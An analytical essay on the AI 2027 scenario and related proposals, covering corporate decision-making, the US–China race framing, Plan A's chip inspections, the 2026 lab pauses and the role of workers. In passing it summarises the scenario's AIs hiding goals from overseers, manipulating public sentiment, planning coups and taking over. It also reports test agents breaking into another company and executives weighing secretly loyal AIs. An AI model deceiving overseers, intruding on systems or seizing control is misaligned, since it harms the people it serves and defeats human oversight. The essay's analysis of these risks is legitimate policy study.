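In January 2027 only a small group knows everything Agent-2 can do, and the AI Futures Project lists its members in a footnote. Of the 200 people from OpenBrain, 140 work on making models more capable, 25 on security, monitoring and control, 15 on preparing for dangerous capabilities, and 10 on alignment. The other 10 are executives. Outside the company, 50 executive branch officials and several Chinese spies also know.

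That makes 14 capabilities researchers for every alignment researcher. Nobody on the list represents a legislature, a union, the public or Britain's AI safety institute. OpenBrain had agreed to share models with the institute before deployment, but it counts only external releases as deployment.

The list shows who the writers think would know, rather than who should. Even the figure of ten alignment researchers is in line with their estimate that real AI companies have between zero and a few dozen people working on how to align superhuman AI.

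They also show the secrecy doing harm. In May, OpenBrain sidelines or fires employees who sympathize with AI safety, fearing they might become whistleblowers. At the start of the slowdown ending, OpenBrain instead brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which increases its expertise fivefold and reduces groupthink. Hundreds more soon follow. Bringing in more people is one of the main reasons humans keep control of AI in that ending.

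The newcomers, though, are alignment researchers, followed by executives from rival companies. That makes sense if the problem is technical, since working out what Agent-4 was hiding took expertise that a union official, for example, would not have. It is less clear why technical skill should also entitle people to decide how much risk everyone else takes.

### Who decides

The main turning points, and the people who decide them, are these:

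| Date | Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Build AI mainly to speed up AI research | OpenBrain |
| January 2027 | Keep Agent-2 from the public | OpenBrain |
| February 2027 | Leave OpenBrain in private hands | The President, on the advice of tech leaders |
| July 2027 | Announce AGI and release a cheaper model | OpenBrain |
| October 2027 | Set up an Oversight Committee | The White House, through its contract with OpenBrain |
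| October 2027 | Continue with Agent-4 or slow down | The committee, by 6–4 in both endings |
| November 2027, race ending | Turn down China's offer of a pause | The President, at OpenBrain's urging |
| November 2027, slowdown ending | Merge the trailing companies' projects into OpenBrain | The President, with the companies' consent |
| February 2028, slowdown ending | Try to beat China instead of making a deal | The President, after consulting the committee |
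| 2029, race ending | Replace both countries' AIs with a joint successor | The two governments, at the AIs' suggestion |

Across the two endings, the President makes four of these decisions and OpenBrain makes three. But OpenBrain usually acts first, and the President then chooses among the options that remain. His advisers in February come from the tech industry. In November, when most Americans favor talks with China, OpenBrain's leaders ask him, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he nods.

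The committee includes several government employees and OpenBrain's leaders. Just before setting it up, the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off after intense protests from the company's employees. Before the vote, the chief executive "feigns neutrality" and proposes a compromise that would let the company continue at almost full speed.

The scenario omits how the executives and the officials each voted, so a reader can't tell which group keeps humans in control in one ending or which loses that control in the other. Perhaps the vote is meant only to show that the decision could have gone either way. Still, the breakdown would probably be the most useful detail to add for anyone who wants to know whether government oversight of an AI company would work.

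After the merger, the committee has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the President, and all of them must approve any change to the AIs' written rules. The members wonder whether those rules could balance everyone's interests, and whether "everyone" means all humans or just Americans. They mostly avoid these questions because they have more urgent things to do.

### The labs in Situational Awareness

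Aschenbrenner (2024) gives the labs a large role at first and a smaller one later. He complains that they treat security as an afterthought. In *IV. The Project*, which is about a government AGI project, he writes that San Francisco's researchers can still control what they are making because they are among the few who understand it. Once the national security state becomes alert to AGI, he expects the government to take control and the leading labs to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks).

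In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain absorbs its rivals, and executives sit with government officials on the committee. Aschenbrenner describes a similar merger, but he expects the government to take over the companies, whereas in AI 2027 the leading company mostly wins the government over.

In both texts, people at the labs understand AI first and the rest of the country catches up later. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both used to work at OpenAI, so they may overestimate how much depends on companies like it. Or they may be right, since they have seen more of these companies than most of their critics have.

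### Two essays by chief executives

The heads of the companies also write about the future. Barkett compared *The Intelligence Age*, a September 2024 essay by Sam Altman of OpenAI, with *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Altman's essay is about 1,000 words long and Amodei's is about 10,000.

Barkett argues that the term "sociotechnical imaginary" suits companies as well as states, because a company's vision, like a state's, can make it seem natural that one institution should be in charge of a technology. He worries that companies, unlike states, are not formally accountable for their visions. The contrast is less sharp than he makes it, since South Korea, one of the two original cases, was a dictatorship for much of the time it was building up nuclear power.

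Using critical discourse analysis, which looks at how a text gives its claims authority, he finds four rhetorical moves in both essays.

He calls the first "self-exemption", which means denying that one is a prophet and then acting like one. Amodei writes that AI leaders who talk like prophets put him off, then predicts an end to most cancer and a doubled human lifespan. Altman's disclaimer is a single sentence conceding that the story will not be entirely positive.

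"Teleological naturalization" means presenting AGI as where history was already heading. Altman places the Intelligence Age after the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age. He sums up years of choices by companies and investors as "deep learning worked". Amodei writes that humanity was already moving toward democracy and that AI could get it there sooner.

In "qualified acknowledgment", the writer admits a problem but continues as if the problem changed nothing. Altman, for example, grants that AI will affect jobs, then says that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.

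The last move, "implicit indispensability", makes the company seem necessary while hardly mentioning it. Neither essay discusses competitors, revenue or investors, and Amodei's mentions Anthropic only twice. But readers who want the future he describes will presumably want someone to build the AI.

Barkett argues that a real caveat narrows the claims that follow it, which is a fair test for telling ordinary caution from self-exemption. Amodei arguably passes. He lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of the physical world and the need for data. His main estimate is that AI could speed up biology at least tenfold, though he is open to much larger numbers. Barkett thinks the list mainly makes the predictions look calculated. It may do that, but it also gives readers reasons to expect less than the maximum.

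The claim about indispensability is harder to test. Barkett counts the fact that Amodei barely mentions Anthropic as evidence for it, but if Amodei had praised the company on every page, a critic could have called that self-promotion and counted it as evidence too.

A larger problem is that Barkett has only two texts. He chose them because they belong to the same genre, appeared within weeks of each other, and came from competitors with good reasons to sound different. Since they resemble each other anyway, he infers that the companies' position pushes their leaders toward this kind of writing. He concedes that imitation, coordination or market pressure may explain part of the resemblance. The companies are also not very independent, since Amodei and other founders of Anthropic came from OpenAI. A simpler explanation is that both men wanted to reassure investors and regulators. Barkett considers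 this explanation incomplete, but the resemblance fits it about as well as it fits his own.

Barkett also has no comparison case. He could look for the four moves in an optimistic essay by someone who doesn't run an AI company, such as Andreessen's manifesto. If they appeared there too, they would probably be features of optimistic writing about technology in general. He recommends studying Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which would help show whether the pattern extends across the industry, but not whether it is unique to it.

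### What the scenario writers think of the companies

AI 2027 contains a little of what Barkett describes. Its foreword opens with predictions by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of AGI within five years. It disclaims any "desire to hype AI", then calls superintelligence by the end of the decade "strikingly plausible". That is close to self-exemption, although AI 2027 also includes several notes about its writers' growing uncertainty.

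The resemblance does not extend to risk. AI 2027 puts sarcastic quotation marks around "responsibly" when OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2, because the company's real motive is to concentrate on its research. In the race ending, OpenBrain's leaders are "all-too-easily convinced" that they have dealt with the danger. In the slowdown ending, they finally have enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down, though according to a footnote most people would have needed far less.

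AI 2027 also raises the concern that a company could misuse an AI that obeyed it. In the slowdown ending, a few of the people in charge fantasize about taking over the world. A small group of executives could secretly train the AIs to be loyal to them while the AIs still claimed to obey everyone else. A footnote gives the excuses each side might use. An executive might fear that the President will make the AIs loyal to him personally, while the President might object that nobody voted for the chief executive. The people in charge hold back partly because their allies might betray them, and partly because researchers can now read the AIs' reasoning and might discover the plot.

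By 2026 the writers no longer avoided real names. In Plan A, the AI Futures Project guesses that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind understand the danger but are going ahead anyway, perhaps because each thinks the others would be worse.

OpenBrain's prominence is not a sign of approval. The project says that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation and that it does not endorse many of the choices in either branch. A critic could still object that the project finds it hard to imagine anyone else at the center. Its best answer is Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments bring about the delay until 2040 through decisive action.

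### Dozens of companies and no secrets

Plan A would also change the companies themselves. Axios' *First look* (2026) said the proposal would force labs to be more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo said the plan's first principle was buying time and its second was "total research transparency". All AI research would become public, and dozens of companies around the world would catch up with the leaders.

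A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, by a member of METR's staff, explains that this transparency would, roughly speaking, let everyone see whatever an AI researcher can see, including training code, and run the same experiments. The models themselves and customers' data would stay protected.

The post also describes how little outsiders can learn at present. For its report on the risk of companies losing control of AI, METR could only ask them questions with an obvious link to that risk, not open-ended ones such as "describe your training process in detail." Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they liked. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss all the information. In a related exercise, that group was a single employee, who spent three weeks hiding what they knew from a manager. By comparison, OpenBrain's list of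 250 people looks fairly realistic, and even generous.

Transparency on Plan A's scale would make it much easier to catch a company breaking a rule. It would also require governments to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and require the United States to give up much of its lead over China. The METR employee expects the world will probably have to settle for a weaker system built on outside auditors.

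Plan A also leaves AI development to companies, though to dozens of them rather than the one in AI 2027. That difference matters a great deal to someone who fears that a single chief executive could seize power, but less to someone who thinks companies should not be building superintelligence at all. Publishing the research would not let everyone scrutinize it equally, because few people can read training code. The METR employee expects researchers at competing companies to be among the best watchdogs, so some of the people judging OpenBrain's successors would still work for AI companies.

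### The argument from computing power

The best defense of making OpenBrain the protagonist is that building AGI takes computing power, and companies own most of it. In the scenario, OpenBrain has 20 percent of the world's AI-relevant computing power in August 2027, twice as much as China, and all American companies together have 70 percent. No university, charity or parliament has anything comparable, so a realistic story about who builds AGI has to follow a company.

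This argument is stronger on who can build AGI than on who can stop it. In the slowdown ending, the President uses the Defense Production Act to raise OpenBrain's share of computing power from 20 to 50 percent within weeks. A government that can give a company that much computing power can presumably take some away. OpenBrain also depends on other companies. It gets its computing power in collaboration with a large cloud provider, according to a footnote, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC still makes more than 80 percent of America's AI chips. TSMC's managers could in principle slow OpenBrain more easily than most politicians could, but the company appears in the story mainly as something China might attack.

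Barkett cites the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who argues that public money funded much of the research behind today's AI, although private companies have captured the profits. This past funding doesn't give the public any computing power in 2027, but it does weaken the idea that AGI is a purely private achievement and that companies should therefore naturally decide what to do with it.

### When the companies slow down

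In 2026, calls to slow AI down also came from inside the companies. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its tests. Later that month, Altman said he had talked to White House officials about the "need" to slow development, as reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He added that OpenAI had helped word a petition on the subject, which employees of several labs signed.

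OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August, and its *Path to Astra* reports that it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes pausing some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed outside evaluators embedded in the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later in September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models again.

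These pauses are some evidence against AI 2027's picture of companies that never stop voluntarily, but they were short. Two weeks is about a sixth of a three-month lead, so a company in OpenBrain's position could pause for that long and still be ahead. OpenAI also stopped after its agents had attacked another company, whereas OpenBrain's committee has only suspicious test results as evidence.

The petition's signatories said that no lab could risk slowing down alone under "intense competitive pressure". Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone might be safer if all the labs slowed down together, but any lab that slows down alone loses ground. Fortune reported that the labs therefore want government-backed rules that bind every company at once and let outsiders check compliance.

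AI 2027 offers a reason to be suspicious when AI companies ask for regulation, because the trailing companies in its scenario start arguing for it only when they are losing. That explanation doesn't fit 2026 very well, when some of the strongest companies were asking for rules. A leader can also benefit from a slowdown that keeps every company in its current position, but Anthropic and OpenAI had also interrupted their own work, which delayed them.

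For now, the companies decide when to pause and resume. OpenAI said in September that it would restart training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, so OpenAI itself decides whether they are good enough. With embedded evaluators, more people would know what is going on, but they would not necessarily have a say in these decisions. Even if a rule bound every American company, OpenBrain's executives could still make their argument for continuing with Agent-4, which is that a Chinese company is two months behind.

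## The United States–China race

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's executives can cite a Chinese rival as a reason to continue because everyone present believes the rival is racing too. The scenario has to bring China into the race first, because the Chinese government it depicts initially has little interest in AGI.

### How China joins the race

In the story, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI-relevant computing power in mid-2026. It smuggles banned chips, buys older ones, and makes its own, which are about three years behind the best. The leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is a fictional stand-in for firms such as DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba, and it trails OpenBrain by about six months. The AI Futures Project compares this lag with a real one. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1, but the project thinks the true gap was wider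 because OpenAI had probably had a similar model for some time.

The General Secretary of the Communist Party prefers manufacturing and distrusts software companies. Hawks in the party warn him that he can no longer ignore the race to AGI, and he gives in. He begins to nationalize AI research, and over the next year the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent. More than 80 percent of new chips go to a site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

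In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies may get only one chance to steal an OpenBrain model, so China's leaders must choose between taking Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model. In February 2027 they order the theft of Agent-2. The US President retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little immediate damage because China has cut the Tianwan site off from outside networks. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan.

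Each step assumes something about what Chinese leaders want:

| Step in the story | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| The General Secretary commits to a big AI push | Chinese leaders will come to see AGI as close and decisive, as many Americans in the field do |
| DeepCent absorbs the best researchers | They will put one research goal ahead of competition among Chinese firms |
| Spies steal Agent-2 | They will risk a confrontation in order to speed up AI research |
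| China carries on after the cyberattacks | They will respond to pressure by working harder, not by seeking a deal |

Most of the plot depends on the General Secretary's change of mind. A government that wanted AI mainly for its factories might still steal American software, but it would have much less reason to send most of its new chips to a single research site.

AI 2027 tells this part of its story from the Chinese leadership's point of view. It describes what the General Secretary "had long dreamed of" and the leadership's private doubts about when to steal an American model. It explains in detail how it estimated the number of chips in China, but cites nothing for the General Secretary's opinion of software companies. It also says that the party is "starting to feel the AGI", with a link to an article about the chief scientist of OpenAI. The phrase is partly a joke, but it uses a San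 Francisco slogan to describe China's conversion.

The General Secretary's original view resembles "atoms for development", the South Korean vision of nuclear power, because he judges a technology by what it does for the national economy. AI 2027 predicts that he will replace this view with an American one, in which AI is something one country gets first. That could happen, but the tabletop exercises are little help in judging how likely it is, since the project mentions no Chinese officials among past players.

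China is not simply the villain, however. In the race ending, it offers a pause, which the American President rejects. The scenario also presents the American fear of China as a belief, not a fact. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes a passage in which officials must, "in their eyes", keep developing AI or they will "catastrophically lose to China".

### The free world's lead

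Aschenbrenner also expects the Chinese Communist Party to recognize the importance of AGI, but he wants the United States to race. He wrote that "the free world's very survival" would be at stake. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also distinguishes between predicting a race and endorsing one, and notes that AI 2027 only predicts one.

His argument is partly about safety. A country with a "healthy lead" can use some of it to work on alignment at the critical moment, whereas a country that is only just ahead can't do so without risking its lead. America could then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

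Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find several gaps in this plan. China might start a war before the United States finished building superintelligence. An American monopoly on superintelligence could protect against a dictator abroad, but it could also help one at home. The plan also works only if the American government cares enough about safety to use its lead to work on it, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

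The risk of war is a particular problem for Aschenbrenner's argument, because the risk grows if Chinese leaders agree with him. If they thought the loser of the race would be at the winner's mercy, they would have a strong reason to use force to stop the United States from winning. In AI 2027, Chinese Communist Party members discuss blockading or invading Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips.

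The slowdown ending nearly illustrates his idea. OpenBrain uses part of its lead to work on alignment, humans keep control, and America tries to beat China. But the committee chooses this course by only two votes, and in the other ending OpenBrain has the same lead and doesn't use it this way.

### From a warning about rhetoric to a "dangerous fiction"

Criticism of race rhetoric began almost as soon as the rhetoric itself. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and that September Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would "become the leader in the world". *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cited Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on the growing rhetoric of an AI "arms race".

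Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that the story of a race carries risks apart from those of actually racing. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which draws on their paper, explains one way this could happen. People who believe they are in a race begin to treat ethical considerations as "impediments" and drop them. Whether or not anyone else is racing, precautions and cooperation between research groups then become less likely.

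By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, had gone further. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as writing that the story of the United States and China racing to dominate the world through AI began as "a fiction" and in important ways remained one. A race requires more than one country, but he found that hardly anyone outside the West promoted the stronger versions of the story. He thought the real race to AGI was mainly among American companies.

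He also argued that many of the people telling the story benefited from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article based on a paper he co-wrote, gives examples. In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used competition with China to support every proposal.

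This is good evidence that companies find the story useful, but it doesn't show that the story is false, since companies can also benefit from true claims. Determining whether the story is true requires looking at China.

### What Chinese policy shows

In an article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, concluded that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". Most of the government's influential advisers thought that current methods were a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. The government's main aim was to get businesses to adopt AI, as part of moving the economy away from cheap exports. They found no sign of a huge state project, and a law passed in April 2025 promised private firms stronger rights, which is close to the opposite of nationalizing them.

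Transformer adds that China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 commits only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", and the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose" AI. The article also notes that Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. This comparison is better evidence of the developers' resources than of their aims, since a developer with less money may still be trying to win.

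The strongest point is that the Chinese government had made no concerted move to centralize computing power. Officials could leave an ambition out of a published plan much more easily than they could hide a project that took most of the country's new AI chips. The AI Futures Project likewise admits that the nationalization it predicted for mid-2026 doesn't seem to have happened.

Some evidence suggests that China is racing to build AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a plan by the Bank of China to invest a trillion yuan, and a Reuters report that the authorities told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. But a government that wanted AI for its factories might also make that investment and give that advice. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall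 Ferguson (2026) takes the race for granted, describing two "barely controlled" races, one between companies and one between superpowers.

Outsiders can't see how the Chinese government makes its decisions. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that scholars have to infer Chinese intentions from public messages and successive drafts of rules because there are no open hearings. Public documents are reasonable evidence that China had no crash program for AGI by the spring of 2026, but weaker evidence of what its leaders privately want, and weaker still of what they would do if an American company announced something like Agent-2.

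For OpenBrain's committee, China's aims may also matter less than its abilities. A Chinese company two months behind would still have a model like Agent-4 two months later, even if its motives were purely commercial. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is stronger against the claim that China would refuse to slow down. If China's leaders never set out to win a race to AGI, they might give it up fairly readily.

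### Do race stories cause races?

Many critics believe that talking about a race can cause one. In June 2026, Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy published a collection of essays on the "arms race" framing. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the contributors think the framing is powerful more because it becomes self-fulfilling than because it is accurate. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that China may feel compelled to race if the framing takes hold.

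The argument has two steps. First, the story leads American officials to race, and then China responds.

American officials came to believe that the United States was in a race with China. Senators from both parties, Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell, talked about beating China at a hearing in May 2025, and Axios reported that President Biden's senior officials brought every background conversation back to China. But they may not have needed a lobbyist to persuade them, because China had published its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

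The story of a race with China has justified opposite policies. Under Biden, officials restricted exports of advanced chips so that China wouldn't reach AGI first. Under Trump, Nvidia and some officials argued that America would win by getting the world to run on American technology, and the government loosened the restrictions. Because the story can justify both banning a chip and selling it, it doesn't explain either decision very well. It may do more to limit which arguments people in Washington can make, since almost nobody there can propose a policy that would let China win.

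There is much less evidence about China's response. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, whose first line states that the United States is in a race for global dominance. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant remarked that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is the effect the critics describe, but the evidence is a single remark from one conference.

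The wording of Chinese plans also fits the theory, though only loosely. AGI appears in the Five-Year Plan but not in the earlier AI+ Initiative. American rhetoric may have contributed to that change, but AI had also improved a great deal by then.

The effects of American stories about a race are also hard to separate from the effects of American actions. A Chinese official who wants a bigger AI program may be reacting to the loss of advanced chips, which would worry him even if no American had ever called it a race. To show that the stories mattered, a researcher would need to find a decision in Beijing that officials justified by citing American talk. Researchers are unlikely to find one soon because the deliberations are so secretive.

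In AI 2027, China's General Secretary avoids a big AI push until hawks tell him that a race is under way, which is the process the scenario's critics fear. Its writers and Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore agree that China was not racing in 2025 and that it could be drawn in. They disagree about whether to describe that future in public. Kokotajlo and his colleagues hope that a frightening account will lead people to prevent it, while the critics fear that the account will make a race seem normal. There is little evidence for either effect, and both could occur in different readers.

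### How Plan A changes the relationship

Plan A also centers on the United States and China. In 2029 an American president proposes that the two countries regulate AI together, and China agrees.

In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander gives two reasons why the team finds it believable that China would accept an agreement. Chinese leaders would share many American worries about AI, including social disruption and the risk of extinction. They would also be behind in the race, so an agreement that forced a tie would improve their position.

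The two governments don't trust each other, so the writers tried to design a deal that would be worth having even if the other side cheated as much as it could. It works in three stages:

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few factories can make them, in places such as Taiwan, the United States and China, and inspectors check that the chips go only to licensed customers.
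2. They find the chips that already exist. Most are in enormous data centers that use a power plant's worth of electricity, and sales records help to trace the rest. The team estimates that this would locate 98.5 percent of them.
3. They move these chips to licensed data centers, called "whitesites", where each side's auditors can check what the other is doing. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop.

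Companies would keep training AI in these data centers, below a capability limit that both countries would raise at the same time. Other countries would join later and have almost no say.

The deal still requires some trust, at least in the figure of 98.5 percent. In AI 2027, China has chips equivalent to about 3 million of Nvidia's H100s in mid-2026. Hiding 1.5 percent of that stock would give it a secret supply equivalent to about 45,000 H100s, and by 2029 the total would presumably be much larger. The team calculates that a secret project of this relative size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The deal would be far more dangerous if the project needed only three years. Alexander also cites the hidden chips as one reason not to hold AI back indefinitely.

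MIRI has proposed a stricter agreement, also led by the United States and China. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose stopping progress towards superintelligence for as long as alignment requires, possibly for decades. The agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1, and would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, it would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and they concede that there isn't yet the political will for an agreement.

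The two proposals rely on much the same methods, such as tracking chips and inspecting data centers. The main difference is that under Plan A, governments keep building more capable AI. That probably makes Plan A more acceptable to companies and voters, but it also requires inspectors to judge how capable a system is, which is harder than measuring the computing power used to train it.

Plan A assumes that America behaves wisely, so its account of China is again the part that most needs testing. It argues that China would agree partly because China knows it is losing a race. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that Beijing never cared so much about winning, a forced tie would be worth less to Beijing than Plan A assumes. Beijing would also give up less by stopping, but it would still have to let American auditors into its chip factories and data centers. Alexander himself mentions that the 2015 nuclear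 deal with Iran, which also relied on inspections, barely lasted two years.

### The talks of 2026

In September 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed AI during a round of trade negotiations in the United States. It was the first dialogue on AI within those negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which reported a statement by the Chinese Commerce Ministry. Later that month, Xi Jinping visited Washington, and he and Trump agreed to continue the talks and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

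The White House called the talks the U.S.–China Super Intelligence Dialogue and said that both leaders had agreed to use the term, while Beijing called them the China–U.S. AI Dialogue. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", but the ministry continued to write "artificial intelligence". A ministry spokesman also said that the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

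The difference may be mostly diplomatic tact, since Trump dislikes the older term. But it fits the evidence on Chinese policy, in which superintelligence hardly appears. It is also a reason not to treat the American name as proof that both governments now expect the same future.

The warning channel is modest. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the White House announcement, noted that the two sides had not settled when it would open, which incidents would justify using it or what they would tell each other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country would be a likely trigger. He added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security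 Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

None of this involves counting chips, inspecting data centers or limiting what anyone builds, but the talks are some evidence against the idea that race rhetoric makes cooperation impossible. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that spring that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard", yet by the autumn he was leading preparations for the talks with China. In the meantime, AI agents had attacked real organizations, which may have mattered more than rhetoric.

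According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November 2026 that the two countries also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". They were due to take the dialogue further when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reported that he also warned that neither country should have illusions about their differences. A shared method for testing models would be a small step towards Plan A, because governments have to agree on how to measure AI's capabilities before they can limit them.

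## Workers and civil society in the scenarios

Ordinary workers and citizens appear quite often in AI 2027. They lose jobs, protest in Washington, answer pollsters and eventually collect a basic income, but what they do has little effect on the plot.

### Jobs, protests and polls in AI 2027

In AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's scenario, the first protest comes in late 2026. By then, AI can do everything students learn in a computer science degree. The job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, while people who can manage teams of AIs are "making a killing". Many people fear that their own jobs will go next, and 10,000 protesters gather in Washington. The story then turns to a Pentagon contract and never returns to that protest.

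The public mood gets worse in 2027. In July, companies have nearly stopped hiring new programmers, and 60 percent of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain while only 25 percent approve. By October, AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, but it has also created some jobs, and unemployment has risen by only about one percentage point in a year.

These are the main things that people outside the leadership do or think, and what comes of them:

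| Event | What follows |
|---|---|
| Late 2026: 10,000 people protest in Washington | Nothing |
| July 2027: outside evaluators find that Agent-3-mini is extremely dangerous | OpenBrain releases it a week after giving it to them |
| August 2027: OpenBrain's net approval nears −40 percent | The White House offers job training and unemployment insurance, then concentrates on the arms race |
| October 2027: a leaked memo causes a backlash | The government tightens its control over OpenBrain |
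| October 2027: OpenBrain's employees protest | The White House gives up the idea of replacing the chief executive |
| October 2027, slowdown ending: the public puts pressure on the committee | The committee votes to slow down, partly for this reason |
| November 2027, race ending: most Americans favor talks with China | The President refuses |
| July 2028, slowdown ending: the public favors a deal with China | The two countries sign one, partly for this reason |

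The public matters, especially in the slowdown ending, but mostly because politicians have to manage its mood. After the vote to slow down, some people want AI shut down, others want to race faster, and activists talk about basic income and open source. They "can't agree on an exact complaint", and nobody turns the anger into a demand and negotiates over it. No labor unions or labor strikes appear in the main story.

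The backlash also begins before the story splits, so the committee faces the same angry public in both endings but votes differently. If a federation of unions had spent October demanding that OpenBrain switch off Agent-4 until outsiders had examined it, the campaign could plausibly have changed the two votes that separate the endings. Leaving out organized groups therefore assumes that no such group would form in time or that the committee would ignore it, and the story offers no argument for either assumption.

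OpenBrain's own employees are the exception, and their protest succeeds. The scene resembles events at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Kokotajlo worked there at the time, so it makes sense that he would take employees seriously as a force, and that he had an AI company's employees in mind.

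### People who are happy to be replaced

Once AI becomes superhuman, workers in both endings stop objecting. In the race ending, copies of Agent-5 in government manage the economic transition "so adroitly that people are happy to be replaced". The slowdown ending repeats the sentence with Safer-4 in place of Agent-5.

In the race ending this is sinister, because the AI is preparing to take over from the people it has made happy. The repetition may be deliberate, to show that most people couldn't tell a trustworthy AI from a treacherous one. But in the slowdown ending the sentence also lets the scenario avoid a political problem. Millions of people lose their jobs, and nobody has to bargain with them because the AI knows what they need.

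The public's feelings about AI may also not have formed freely. When OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Safer-4 in May 2028, it instructs the model to improve public sentiment about AI, and according to a note, the public doesn't know about this instruction. Pro-democracy protests bring down the Chinese government in 2030, but they turn into a bloodless coup that AIs have planned for years, and similar events follow in other countries.

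In 2029, most people live on a basic income or work in "makeshift government jobs". The scenario raises the question whether civil society should debate some alternative. Some people want to consult the superintelligence, and others fear that it could talk humanity into anything. The debate doesn't get much further, and the government mostly leaves people to work out the transition for themselves.

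### The people who record their work

In January 2027, OpenBrain pays people to record themselves solving long tasks so that Agent-2 can learn from them. The AI Futures Project calculates in a note that about 20,000 full-time workers, paid $100 an hour for 2,000 hours a year, cost $4 billion a year. At $200,000 each, these workers are presumably skilled professionals, and they earn far more than the data workers in poorer countries who label images or moderate content.

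AI 2027 gives one sentence and a footnote to the 20,000 professionals OpenBrain pays to help train Agent-2, although they are training their own replacements. It is hard to say what would happen if they refused. Their work is presumably useful, since OpenBrain pays $4 billion for it, but OpenBrain also trains Agent-2 on large amounts of synthetic data. The wage bill is small beside the $100 billion it had spent on data centers by late 2025, and it could probably find another 20,000 professionals at the same price. A refusal would matter only if many of them acted together, which is difficult for contractors who may never meet.

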